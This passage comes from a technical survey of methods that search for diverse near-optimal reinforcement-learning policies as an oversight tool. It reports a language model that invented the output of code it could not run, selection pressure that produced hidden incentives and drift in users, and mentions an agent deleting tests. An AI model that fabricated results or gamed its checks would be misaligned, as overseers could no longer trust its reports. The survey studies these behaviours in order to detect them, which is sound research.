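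The filter also accepts trivial changes. Suppose the robot can beep while moving, and route A's policy beeps with a probability of 0.05. A robot that follows A exactly but beeps once still breaks the vase, yet its total of 3.94 passes the threshold of 3. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding unusual actions may overemphasise invisible changes.

As an optional remedy, they add a second reward. After training each policy, they train a network to predict the written reward from the states and actions that the policy encounters. Later policies earn more where the prediction is wrong, which favours strategies that collect different kinds of reward. This would probably not help with the vase, because the written reward does not include the harm to it. Every step subtracts one point on both routes, so a network trained on A would also predict the rewards along B correctly.

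A measure based on states avoids the beeping problem if the state records the robot's position and not its noises. SMERL, Diverse Successive Policies and DOMiNO all use states or features of them. The insulin experiment described earlier gives another reason to use states, because small differences in dose led to large differences in the patients' glucose. But a search based only on position would not favour a quieter policy, even if the beeping woke a hospital ward.

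*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines a state-based measure with both kinds of constraint. It trains all its policies in one network and, as in DOMiNO, compares each with the policy most like it. The written reward counts only when the policies are different enough. The difference reward counts when they are too similar, or when the return has already reached a target. Chen and colleagues added the return target because two policies drawn to the same optimum can destabilise training by attracting and repelling each other at once. The target lets them settle near the optimum without coinciding.

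On two navigation tasks with several optimal solutions, only DGPO and reward switching found them all. DGPO converged more than 1.7 times as fast as reward switching on the easy task and 15 times as fast on the hard one. Chen and colleagues attribute this speed to training all the policies in a single run with one shared network, whereas reward switching trains each policy in a separate stage.

### Repulsion at larger scale

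*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to policies that play video games from pixels and to language models. Its method, RePPO, gives each policy its own network, or its own small add-on to a shared language model. It starts from a score for the whole population:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

Here fᵢ is a policy's return, bᵢ is its behaviour descriptor, and ℓ now sets how far the repulsion reaches. The second sum covers every pair of policies. Two policies with returns of 90 and 89 and identical descriptors score 179 − 89.5 = 89.5, about the same as one policy alone. If the descriptors are a distance ℓ apart, the penalty drops to 32.9 and the score rises to 146.1.

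Following this score exactly caused training to collapse in all three runs on a simulated humanoid, and the best policy's return averaged 282 instead of 8,336. With four identical policies, the weight on each one's own return is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so each can raise the score by doing the task worse. RePPO therefore keeps the weight on return at 1 and limits the strength of the repulsion.

The researchers compared 32 RePPO policies with 32 policies trained by ordinary PPO from different random seeds. Both sets used the same total number of simulated steps. The researchers used foot contacts as the behaviour descriptor. The table gives the average return and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours in a set.

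| Task | Return, ordinary PPO | Return, RePPO | Behaviours, ordinary PPO | Behaviours, RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,683 | 3,011 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,125 | 4,419 | 1.04 | 6.02 |
| Humanoid | 6,744 | 6,130 | 1.28 | 6.38 |
| Walker | 6,191 | 4,035 | 1.15 | 4.59 |

Changing only the random seed produced hardly any variety in foot contacts. But perhaps few of the RePPO policies count as near-optimal by the standards used so far. The method sets no return threshold during training, and the table includes every policy that kept at least 10 per cent of the best known return (25 per cent for the ant). On the half-cheetah, the average RePPO policy kept only 43 per cent of the best known return.

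Results were better in the video games, where RePPO's average scores were close to or above those of ordinary PPO in all four. The most striking case was Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. Every policy from ordinary training patrolled near the sea floor, but in four of five runs the best RePPO policy stayed just below the surface and outscored them all. Over the five runs, the best RePPO policies averaged 3,382 points, compared with 1,907 for ordinary training. An overseer who took 1,907 as the best return would have set the threshold for near-optimality far too low and thought the adopted policy much better than it was.

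### Language models trained to write differently

The researchers also trained groups of five language models from each of two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, rewarding them for correct answers to mathematics problems. The descriptor measured how much code, checking, mathematical notation and list formatting their solutions contained. Incorrect solutions counted as zero on every measure, so a model couldn't gain by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

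| Base model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Behaviours | Author identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Ordinary PPO | 42.3 | 1.04 | 41 |
| Qwen3 | RePPO | 41.3 | 1.85 | 82 |
| Granite | Ordinary PPO | 56.0 | 1.03 | 53 |
| Granite | RePPO | 55.0 | 2.57 | 81 |

The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell which of the five models had written a solution (guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time). On average, the RePPO models kept about 98 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary training, which would satisfy a tolerance of 5 per cent. Adding random noise to the weights had also produced language models with similar scores and different answers, but here the differences are consistent enough for the classifier to recognise which model wrote a solution.

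Most of the differences were in presentation, but one of them is more interesting to an overseer. A Qwen3 model included Python code in 92 per cent of its solutions, usually after solving the problem in prose. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the code would print only about half the time. The reward was based only on the final answer, so it didn't penalise the false output. The descriptor encouraged the habit because it counted code without checking it.

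### Cost, guarantees and starting points

| Method | Order of training | Rule on return | Basis of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL | together | bonus only near the best return | states |
| Diverse Successive Policies | one after another | adjustable weight | average features |
| DOMiNO | together | adjustable weight for each policy | average features |
| Reward switching | one after another | no minimum | actions |
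| DGPO | together | target return | states |
| RePPO | together | no minimum | chosen descriptors |

Training policies one after another takes one run per policy, and each run can start only after the previous one finishes. Training them together is faster and, with a shared network, can also reduce the total experience needed. RePPO uses separate networks for its control policies, so the computation it needs grows with the number of policies, but it was still practical with eight policies that learned from pixels.

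An overseer usually has an adopted policy already, which suits methods that add one policy at a time because the adopted policy can be the first member of the collection. Reward switching needs the adopted policy's action probabilities, while Diverse Successive Policies needs only its average features and its return. Adapting DOMiNO would mean adding the adopted policy to the set, keeping it fixed, and training the other policies to differ from it.

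None of these methods guarantees that a neural network will satisfy the limit on return or find the most different policy. Zahavy and colleagues concede that DOMiNO applies algorithms for convex problems to one that is not convex. The problem in each round of Diverse Successive Policies is easier, because the stored policies and the difference reward are fixed. If the policy is a table of action probabilities, each round is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly. The final collection still depends on which policy came first.

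The same reasoning makes it easier to search for a specific harm. Let r_d be 1 whenever the robot blocks the fire exit and 0 otherwise. We can then solve the constrained problem to find how often a near-optimal policy could block the exit. With only routes A and D available, it could do so in 45 per cent of episodes at a tolerance of 1 per cent, as found earlier, and in 90 per cent at a tolerance of 2 per cent. With a neural network, the search gives only a lower bound, since better training might find a policy that blocks the exit more often.

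Whatever the method, the overseer should measure the finished policies' returns again in fresh episodes. Training adjusts the multiplier using noisy estimates of return, so a policy trained to stay just above the threshold can easily end up just below it.

### Reaching policies that a local scan misses

Chen and colleagues observe that when good strategies are far apart, perturbing one may not reveal the others. A reward for behaving differently gives training a direction, unlike random noise, and thousands of updates can then move all the weights together.

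These methods also avoid some of the obstacles between strategies. A new policy that starts from random weights has not yet learned to pass a pillar on either side, so a difference reward can steer it to the right before it becomes good at going left. Policies trained together can also separate at this early stage. Starting from the adopted policy's weights would save time on learning basic skills but would bring back the obstacle between strategies.

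These methods ignore distance in weight space. A search might find route B far from the adopted network's weights, even though a tiny change to those weights would also have produced it. Finding an alternative this way shows that it exists, but a local scan is still needed to find out whether the adopted policy is close to it.

### Policies that ordinary training might never reach

The difference reward produces behaviours that training on the written reward alone might never find. In Seaquest, none of the 40 policies from ordinary training patrolled near the surface, even though doing so earned far more points. From this we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 7 per cent of ordinary runs would find that strategy, so the true figure could be 5 per cent or practically zero.

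A useful test is to turn off the difference reward and continue training on the written reward. If the policy returns to the adopted behaviour, only the difference reward was keeping it away. If it stays, it is probably close to a local optimum, and ordinary training that reached that point would stay there too. Zhou and colleagues designed reward switching to find policies that stay. DOMiNO's policies are more likely to drift, because its training gives up some return to make them different.

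Even if a policy stays in place, ordinary training might not reach it from a random start. To estimate how likely it is to do so, the overseer has to run ordinary training from many seeds and count how often the behaviour appears. For a harmful alternative such as route D, the count helps distinguish a behaviour that the next training run might produce from one that appears only when someone searches for it. The count hardly matters for a harmless alternative, because the designers can deploy the policy they have found.

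## Searching with populations and behaviour archives

The methods in the previous section change the reward so that new policies learn to behave differently. A search can instead maintain a collection of policies, make altered copies of them, and select which to keep. Whether a harmless alternative such as route B stays in the collection depends on the selection rule.

### Population-based training

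Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings of the training algorithm such as its learning rate. One version has five steps:

1. Start many agents with different random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each one separately for a while (between 1 and 10 million steps in their reinforcement-learning experiments).
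3. Rank the agents by their average reward over the last ten episodes.
4. Overwrite each agent in the bottom 20 per cent with a copy of a random agent from the top 20 per cent.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and go back to step 2.

The researchers compared this with training the same number of agents without copying. On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, the best of 40 agents reached 106 per cent of human performance with copying and 93 per cent without it. On four Atari games, the best of 80 reached 181 per cent with copying and 147 per cent without it.

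Copying winners is good for finding one strong policy but tends to eliminate the alternatives. Suppose six of ten delivery robots follow route A, three follow B and one follows C. In the first round, copies of A overwrite the C robot and one B robot. In the second, they overwrite the last two B robots. Route B disappears even though it scores only one point less than A, because copying depends on rank and not on the size of the gap.

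Noisy returns wouldn't preserve B for long. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, averages over ten episodes have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so B would often rank above A. But each copy may still end the overwritten agent's line of descent, and a line that has ended cannot return. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an Atari experiment and an image generator. In both, several lines survived for a long time, but all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. The final population may therefore resemble checkpoints from one training run more than a set of independent runs. An overseer can preserve some of the variety by saving each agent before a copy overwrites it.

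### Rewarding the variety of a whole population

In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues counter this loss by rewarding the population for its overall variety. They describe each policy by the actions it takes in a shared sample of states, and calculate the similarity k of every pair with a Gaussian kernel, as in the earlier comparison of trajectories.

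The similarities form a square matrix K, and the population's diversity is the determinant, det K. For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0 if they act identically and close to 1 if they act very differently. With more policies, it is 0 if any two act identically.

Unlike the determinant, the average distance between pairs can be highest when some policies are duplicates. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes each policy's behaviour. Four policies at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have an average distance of 0.67, the highest possible, while four policies evenly spaced from 0 to 1 have an average of 0.56. The determinant is 0 for the set with duplicates and positive for the evenly spaced set.

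The training objective adds the two goals together:

total = Σ J(πᵢ) + λ · det K

The researchers prove that, in a finite environment with enough distinct optimal policies, there is a value of λ for which this total is highest only when every member of the population is a different optimal policy. The delivery task has only one optimal route, so variety lowers the combined return. Four robots on route A have a combined return of 360, compared with 354 for one robot on each route. Since the determinant cannot exceed 1, λ must exceed 6 for the varied population to have the higher total.

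Their algorithm switches λ between 0 and 0.5, favouring the setting that has more often improved reward. This makes sense if variety is only a means to a higher return, and they report better performance on a difficult simulated humanoid. An overseer who wants the alternatives themselves would need to keep λ above 0, because at 0 the algorithm stops encouraging diversity.

### When selection brings out a hidden incentive

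Copying the best-performing agents can also change what agents learn to do, even if the reward stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on both its current and previous actions.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
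|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current step, but in the long run an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the training algorithm to consider only the immediate reward, so the agent was supposed to defect. They wanted a short-sighted agent because it would have nothing to gain from altering its future circumstances.

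Agents almost never learned to cooperate without population-based training, but often did when the researchers used it to tune the learning rate, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Each agent was still trained without regard to the future, but population-based training compared agents after their earlier actions had taken effect, when cooperators had higher rewards.

Cooperation emerged even when copying took place after every step, perhaps because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and is benefiting from it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that uses no population, also learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point.

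Krueger and colleagues then moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another agent benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without a population. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

A second experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic and changed how likely they were to return. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps population-based training replaced less accurate recommenders with copies of more accurate ones. Over 20 trials, this raised accuracy faster but also changed the users faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, those from population-based training had changed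 their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Moving recommenders between copies of the service did not reduce this drift in users. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can increase it, but not by how much on a real service.

Two equally accurate recommenders can therefore be near-optimal alternatives that differ in how much they have changed their audience. An overseer can see this difference only by measuring the audience as well as the recommendations.

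The experiments also show that using a population biases which near-optimal policies are sampled. Suppose each delivery robot keeps the same building from one episode to the next, and one of them props open a fire door, which saves a step on every later delivery. Copying would spread that habit through the population, even if ordinary training on single episodes never rewarded it. Resetting the building before each evaluation removes the advantage. But if the adopted policy came from population-based training, the overseer should also run the search without resets to see which behaviours that training favours.

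### Novelty search

Selecting on return can also lead a search into a dead end. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* describes a task in which a simulated robot must navigate a maze full of cul-de-sacs.

A search that rewards closeness to the goal tends to get stuck in a dead end near it. The 2012 paper credits Lehman and Stanley with novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards only behaviour unlike anything found before. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved the hardest maze in 48 of 100 runs, while a search that rewarded progress towards the goal solved it in none.

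Novelty search alone is a poor way to find near-optimal alternatives because it ignores return. The search needs to keep policies with high return without letting the best kind of behaviour displace all the others.

### The MAP-Elites loop

MAP-Elites does this by making policies compete only with others that behave similarly. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the algorithm. The user chooses a few behaviour descriptors, and each combination of their ranges is a cell in the archive. After placing some random policies in their cells, the algorithm repeats four steps:

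1. Choose a stored policy at random as the parent.
2. Copy it and change the copy slightly, for example by adding noise to its weights.
3. Run the copy and record its return and descriptors.
4. Find the copy's cell. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if its return is higher than that of the policy already there, which it then replaces.

Now apply this to the four routes, with one descriptor for whether the vase breaks and another for whether the robot blocks the exit.

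| | Exit clear | Exit blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | B (89) | D (88) |
| Vase broken | A (90) | empty |

Three of the four cells fill up. Routes B and C belong in the same cell, and B has the higher return, so the archive keeps only B, whichever route the search finds first. If B later turned out to wake patients in a ward that C avoids, C would be the better route, but the archive would not contain it. A separate log of every near-optimal policy the search evaluates would preserve C.

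The fourth cell may be empty because no route both breaks the vase and blocks the exit, or because the search hasn't found one. Mouret and Clune point out that an empty cell can have either cause.

Researchers often judge an archive by adding up the returns in its cells, which here gives 90 + 89 + 88 = 267. This sum can mislead an overseer, because a policy that broke the vase, blocked the exit and returned 10 would raise it to 277 without adding a near-optimal alternative. Counting the filled cells whose returns are within the tolerance is more useful.

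### When path length is the only descriptor

Suppose the overseer records only the length of each route, with one cell for each length. The four routes differ in length, so the archive keeps all four and the summed score rises to 354. But the archive now contains only lengths and returns, which don't show that A breaks the vase or that D blocks the exit. If two routes took 11 steps and only one broke the vase, their returns would be equal and the archive would keep whichever the search found first.

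Wider cells make the problem worse. If one cell covers 10 to 11 steps and another covers 12 to 13, A replaces B and D replaces C, leaving only the two harmful routes in the archive. The automatic descriptors described earlier could fail in the same way if they mainly capture length.

### Adding gradients to the archive

Random changes rarely improve a large neural network, so the basic loop works poorly for policies with many weights. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argues that the best policies in different cells probably have much in common and occupy a small part of the search space, even if they behave very differently. This suggests varying a policy along the line that joins it to another stored policy:

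θ′ = θ₁ + σ₁ε + σ₂z(θ₂ − θ₁)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two stored policies, ε is a list of random numbers, z is a single random number, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the two changes.

The PGA-MAP-Elites algorithm combines this step with reinforcement learning. It creates half of the new policies with the formula above and the other half by training stored policies for a few steps to increase the return predicted by a critic (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022, *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*). All the policies share this critic, which learns from the experience they collect.

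According to *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), the training steps are essential only early on, when they find regions with high returns. They can also fill the archive poorly, because they push every policy towards a higher return regardless of which cells are empty. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (Faldor, 2023) gives the critic a target descriptor as an extra input, so it can guide a policy towards a chosen kind of behaviour. This raised the summed archive score by 82 per cent on average across difficult walking and running tasks. The method also produced a single policy that can perform the archive's whole range of behaviours on request.

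*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) uses gradients of the descriptors as well as the return:

θ′ = θ + c₀∇J + c₁∇m₁ + … + cₖ∇mₖ

The gradient ∇J gives the direction in weight space that raises the return fastest, and each ∇mⱼ does the same for descriptor j. The algorithm tries many random sets of coefficients c and gradually favours those that improve the archive most. If one descriptor were the robot's closest distance to the vase, a positive coefficient would move the robot away from it, while c₀ would help to keep the return high. A descriptor that only records whether the vase broke gives no such direction, because most small changes in weights don't change its value of 0 or 1.

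This approach can need far fewer evaluations than earlier methods when exact gradients are available, but in reinforcement learning the gradients usually have to be estimated, and the advantage largely disappears. Tjanaka and colleagues tested two versions on four simulated locomotion tasks. One had summed scores comparable to those of PGA-MAP-Elites on all four tasks but was less efficient on two, while the other had comparable scores on only two.

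### A separate critic for each policy

A shared critic gives every policy the same estimate of which actions are good. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that stores "branches". Each branch contains a policy, a mask that switches off some of the policy's units, a separate critic, and the experience from which that critic learns. Policies with different masks and critics can then develop in different directions under the same reward.

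They want other policies ready partly because requirements missing from the reward may become relevant only after training. On control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, they report better archives than existing methods, judged by summed score, number of filled cells and best return. They also tested whether a finished archive contained suitable policies when the required behaviour changed.

Their archive also favours branches with unusual masks or critics. This could be a disadvantage, since two robots with different masks may both break the vase. It could also be useful for finding policies that differ only in new situations, like the taxi networks that behaved identically until the task became longer. An overseer would need to test the policies in new situations to see whether they differ.

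### Archives of prompts

An archive can store prompts instead of weights, as in *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to control a simulated robot. Each prompt contains editable rules for gathering information, judging progress, committing to actions and recovering from failure. The search creates new prompts by combining sentences from existing ones and revising them based on earlier successes and failures.

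The archive is a 10 × 10 grid with two descriptors. The first is the share of actions that gather information. The second is, roughly, the share that advance the task rather than undo progress or repeat something useless. The second is closely related to performance, so many cells at its low end probably contain poor policies.

During a task, the agent follows one prompt at a time. If it makes no progress for ten steps, the system restores an earlier state and switches to the untried prompt whose descriptors are furthest from the current one's. The researchers tested this on a task with a 2,000-step limit, in which the agent finds objects in simulated rooms and carries them to a destination. All the methods in the table use GPT-4.

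| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reflexion (learns from written self-criticism) | 0.27 |
| CoELA (an agent built from specialist modules) | 0.39 |
| Prompt archive, no switching | 0.31 |
| Prompt archive, switching without regard to behaviour | 0.41 |
| Prompt archive, switching to the most different prompt | 0.47 |

A single prompt from the archive did worse than CoELA, so most of the benefit came from having alternatives to switch to. Some of the benefit may have come from restoring an earlier state, which is often impossible outside a simulator.

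The researchers also tried a similar system on 1,839 navigation episodes, where it raised the success rate from 35.2 to 37.3 per cent. If the two sets of results were independent, that gain would be about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

Prompt archives are attractive for oversight because people can read the prompts and the search does not change the model's weights. An overseer of a programming agent could use the numbers of deleted tests and permission requests as descriptors. The search would then find the best-performing prompt for each combination. However, it would cover only behaviour that prompts can bring out, so it could miss behaviour that requires further training.

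### When an archive beats constrained training

An archive is particularly useful when the overseer can name a few important behaviours but has not chosen a tolerance. Constrained training requires the tolerance in advance, and changing it may require retraining. With an archive, the overseer can apply any tolerance afterwards by ignoring the cells whose returns are too low.

An archive also shows more directly how much each kind of behaviour reduces return. A constrained search tends to settle near the lowest return it allows, but an archive keeps the best route found in each cell. If the archive held a harmless route that returned 81, B would replace that route as soon as the search found B.

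The stored policies can also help the search escape local optima. Mouret and Clune note that altering a policy from one cell sometimes produces a good policy for a distant cell. In an experiment they cite, MAP-Elites found better policies for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

The main drawback is that the search may have to evaluate many policies before it finds a good one for each cell. Constrained training is usually better when episodes are slow or expensive to run, when only one behaviour matters, or when no short list of descriptors captures the differences of interest. It is also better for finding how often a near-optimal policy could cause a particular harm, as in the fire-exit example.

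### Starting from the adopted policy

MAP-Elites normally starts with random policies, but an overseer can put the adopted policy in the archive at the start. This saves time because its descendants can already do the task. The search also reaches further than a local scan, because every alternative it stores can become a parent.

Suppose 6 per cent of slightly altered copies of A follow route B, as in the earlier example. If the search makes fifty copies, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one follows B. Once that copy is in the archive, the search can alter it too, and some of the results may follow routes that no small change to A would produce.

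If the archive records the parent of each policy, the overseer can trace a chain of small changes from the adopted policy to each alternative. Suppose one alternative is three changes away and another is 400. If the nearer one is harmful, it probably deserves attention first, since a little further training might produce it. The length of the chain is only an upper limit on the number of changes needed, though, because the search may have taken a roundabout path.

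The overseer should keep an untouched copy of the adopted policy outside the archive. Otherwise, another policy that follows route A with a slightly higher return would replace it. PGA-MAP-Elites does much the same with its main policy, which it adds to the archive when relevant but never discards, even if similar policies score higher (*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, 2020).

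Starting from one policy also limits the search. If the adopted policy steers the robot to the left of the pillar in the earlier example, its descendants may have trouble reaching the right-hand side, because the archive is unlikely to keep versions that crash. A second archive that starts from random policies can show what the first one missed. If only the second archive contains a good policy for the right-hand side, that route exists but may be hard to reach from the adopted policy. If only the first archive fills a cell, the random search may have needed more time to learn the task.

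## Comparing the alternatives with the behaviour training produced

A search can leave an overseer with hundreds of near-optimal policies, most of which behave much like one another. The overseer can compare them with the adopted policy in four steps:

1. Run the adopted policy and every alternative from the same starting states, with the same random events.
2. Group the alternatives by behaviour and choose one or two from each group.
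3. Find the state where each chosen alternative first parts from the adopted policy.
4. Report the difference in return and the other consequences.

### The same start and the same luck

A simulator produces its random events from a number called a seed. If route A happens to meet a crowd and route B an empty corridor, the difference in their returns is partly luck. Running both policies with the same seeds removes much of that luck. The variance of the difference between two paired episodes is

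2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of each policy's return and ρ is the correlation between the two returns. The number of episodes needed falls by the same factor, 1 − ρ. Telling A from B took about 1,570 episodes per policy in the earlier calculation. With a correlation of 0.9, it would take about 157.

Sharing a seed doesn't always give two runs the same random events. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one list, the runs start using the same numbers for different events as soon as one policy triggers an extra draw. One run might use a number to delay the lift, while the other uses it to move a pedestrian. It is safer to keep separate lists for pedestrians, lifts and the policy's own random choices, each with one entry per time step.

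### Where the policies part

Grouping the alternatives by the harm they cause is a good first step. Suppose 600 near-optimal policies for a delivery robot fall into three groups: those that break the vase, those that block the exit and those that do neither. A general measure of difference can then split the third group into routes B and C. The overseer could pick two policies from each group, the one with the highest return and the one that differs most from A. The size of a group mainly reflects how the search worked, so a small group is not necessarily a rare outcome of training.

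To find where two policies diverge, the overseer runs the adopted policy and checks which action the alternative would take at each state. If the policies choose actions at random, the overseer can use the same random number to select both actions, or look for states where the action probabilities differ by more than a set amount. The overseer then runs both policies from the first real difference to the end of the episode. Suppose C and D leave A's path at the first square, while B leaves it at the fourth.

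| Alternative | Parts from A at | Return compared with A | Vase | Fire exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | square 4 | −1 | intact | clear |
| C | square 1 | −3 | intact | clear |
| D | square 1 | −2 | intact | blocked |

From this table, the designers can now see that one turn at the fourth square leads to a route that leaves the vase intact and scores only one point less.

It also helps to change only one action. The robot takes B's turn at the fork and then follows the adopted policy again. If it goes straight back to A's path and hits the vase, B's better outcome also depends on later decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) uses a similar idea to explain a single agent, showing the outcome of its chosen action beside the outcome another action would have had.

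### Corridors and local problems

Another approach combines the search with the comparison. In *What are my options?*, Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) present Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives (DNA), which starts from a state and searches for differently shaped routes that are nearly as good as the best one. They designed it for agents that move through space, such as a vehicle whose operator dislikes the planned route and wants other options.

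DNA covers the map with overlapping square cells and joins neighbouring cells into corridors. One edge of the last cell is the corridor's exit. For each corridor, the method sets up a local problem with altered rewards:

- Inside the corridor, the agent earns its usual reward.
- If it leaves anywhere except the exit, the episode ends and it earns nothing more.
- If it reaches the exit, it receives the return that the best policy would expect from there, and the episode ends.

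The agent learns a policy for this local problem. The finished alternative follows that policy until it reaches the exit or strays from the corridor, then switches to the best known policy for the rest of the episode.

Brindise and colleagues prove that the alternative's return is at least as high as its score on the local problem. This is because an agent that strays from the corridor scores nothing further in the local problem, but in the real environment it carries on under the best policy and may still collect reward. If the best return from the start is 0.60 and a corridor's local score is 0.57, we know without running the alternative that it keeps at least 95 per cent of the best return.

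The proof requires rewards that are never negative. With the delivery robot's penalty of one point per step, ending the episode early could be better than continuing, and the local score would no longer be a guaranteed lower limit.

A high average return could still come from an agent that seldom gets through the corridor but earns a great deal when it does. A second theorem therefore gives a lower limit on the probability P of reaching the exit without straying:

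P ≥ [V_L − r_max / (1 − γ)] / (γ^τ · V_exit)

Here V_L is the local score, r_max is the largest reward for one step inside the corridor, γ is the discount factor, τ is a lower bound on the number of steps in the trip, and V_exit is the highest expected return at any point on the exit. If there is no reward inside the corridor, V_L is 0.30, V_exit is 0.80 and γ^τ is 0.9, the agent gets through at least about 42 per cent of the time. If the corridor contains much reward, the subtracted term can make this lower limit negative and therefore uninformative.

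### Two ways across a frozen lake

Brindise and colleagues tested DNA on a 10 × 10 version of Frozen Lake, a standard toy environment. The agent starts in one corner and tries to reach the opposite one without falling into a hole. Each move goes in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time and slips to one side or the other in the remaining 10 per cent. The researchers looked at corridors of five cells. A tolerance of 1 per cent produced one option, and a tolerance of 10 per cent added a second. (They write these tolerances as 0.99 and 0.90, the share of the return that a policy keeps.)

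They also ran two versions of a quality-diversity search, using the sequence of cells as the behaviour descriptor. The table shows how often each method's policy got through the corridor in 500 trials.

| Method | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| DNA, guaranteed minimum | 34.1% | 26.2% |
| Quality-diversity search, first version | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Quality-diversity search, second version | not found | 38.2% |

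The guarantees held but were loose, especially for Corridor 2. Brindise and colleagues suggest that a user might accept a lower return for a policy that avoids the holes more reliably. But the two percentages don't show whether Corridor 2 is safer. Its exit is at least 9 steps from the start and short of the goal, while Corridor 1's exit is at least 15 steps away, so an agent in Corridor 1 has more chances to slip. A fairer comparison would count falls over the whole journey.

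The result against quality-diversity search is also preliminary. This kind of search evaluates a policy from sampled episodes, and on slippery ice one policy can produce many different paths, which makes the policy hard to assign to a cell. But the researchers describe their version of the search as basic, and they tested it on only one map.

DNA needs a good estimate of the best return from every state, and someone has to choose the corridors. Brindise and colleagues concede that this choice depends heavily on the application and probably needs a study of its own. A cell that is too wide would hide B behind A, as in a behaviour archive. Every alternative goes back to the best known policy after the corridor, so DNA cannot remove a harm that this policy causes later in the journey.

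### Showing people where two agents disagree

In a larger environment, a table of the states where the policies diverge may have thousands of rows. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a way to choose which ones to show. The program follows one agent and checks at each state which action the second agent would take. When the two actions differ, it runs the second agent from that state for a few steps, then returns to that state and continues along the first agent's path. It then repeats the process with the roles swapped, because the agent it follows determines which states come up.

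The program ranks the partings by how much the two end points differ in value:

importance = | V(end of leader's path) − V(end of other path) |

V is the sum of the two agents' rescaled estimates of future return. This removes divergences that soon stop mattering, such as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place. Short videos show the five highest-ranked divergences, with both agents on screen.

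Amitai and Amir compared these videos with an older method that summarises each agent separately. In the first study, 74 people watched pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, and chose the better player. People who saw the disagreements chose correctly more often for all three pairs. In the second study, 45 people watched cars trained on different rewards, such as driving fast or keeping their distance, and judged which car showed each trait more strongly. The new method was clearly better for one pair, largely because the older method happened to show misleading clips, but had no clear advantage for the other.

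The second study is closer to an overseer's task, because near-optimal alternatives differ more in behaviour than in score, as the cars did. The best Frogger agent had an average score of 110,000, about twice the others' 55,000 and 50,000. The evidence for the method is weaker when the alternatives differ mainly in behaviour.

The agents' value estimates come from the written reward, so they don't reflect anything the reward omits. The divergence between A and B would therefore rank very low, with a difference of only one point out of 90. An overseer should also rank divergences by the listed harms or by how different the resulting states are.

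*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) filters disagreements in a way that suits near-optimal policies better. It keeps the states where both agents expect and achieve a similar return but strongly disagree about how to get it. These disagreements should reflect the agents' preferences rather than a difference in skill. For A and B, the filter would keep the fork.

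### Which situation to show

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell when a change of policy has made an agent worse. The 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. After each of five rounds, the system offered another policy from a set trained in advance. One group saw no demonstration. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

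The board with the largest difference helped most when the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards. People who saw it made the right choice 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the familiar board. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. Satisfaction with the demonstrations hardly differed between the groups, so it would have been a poor guide to which demonstration worked.

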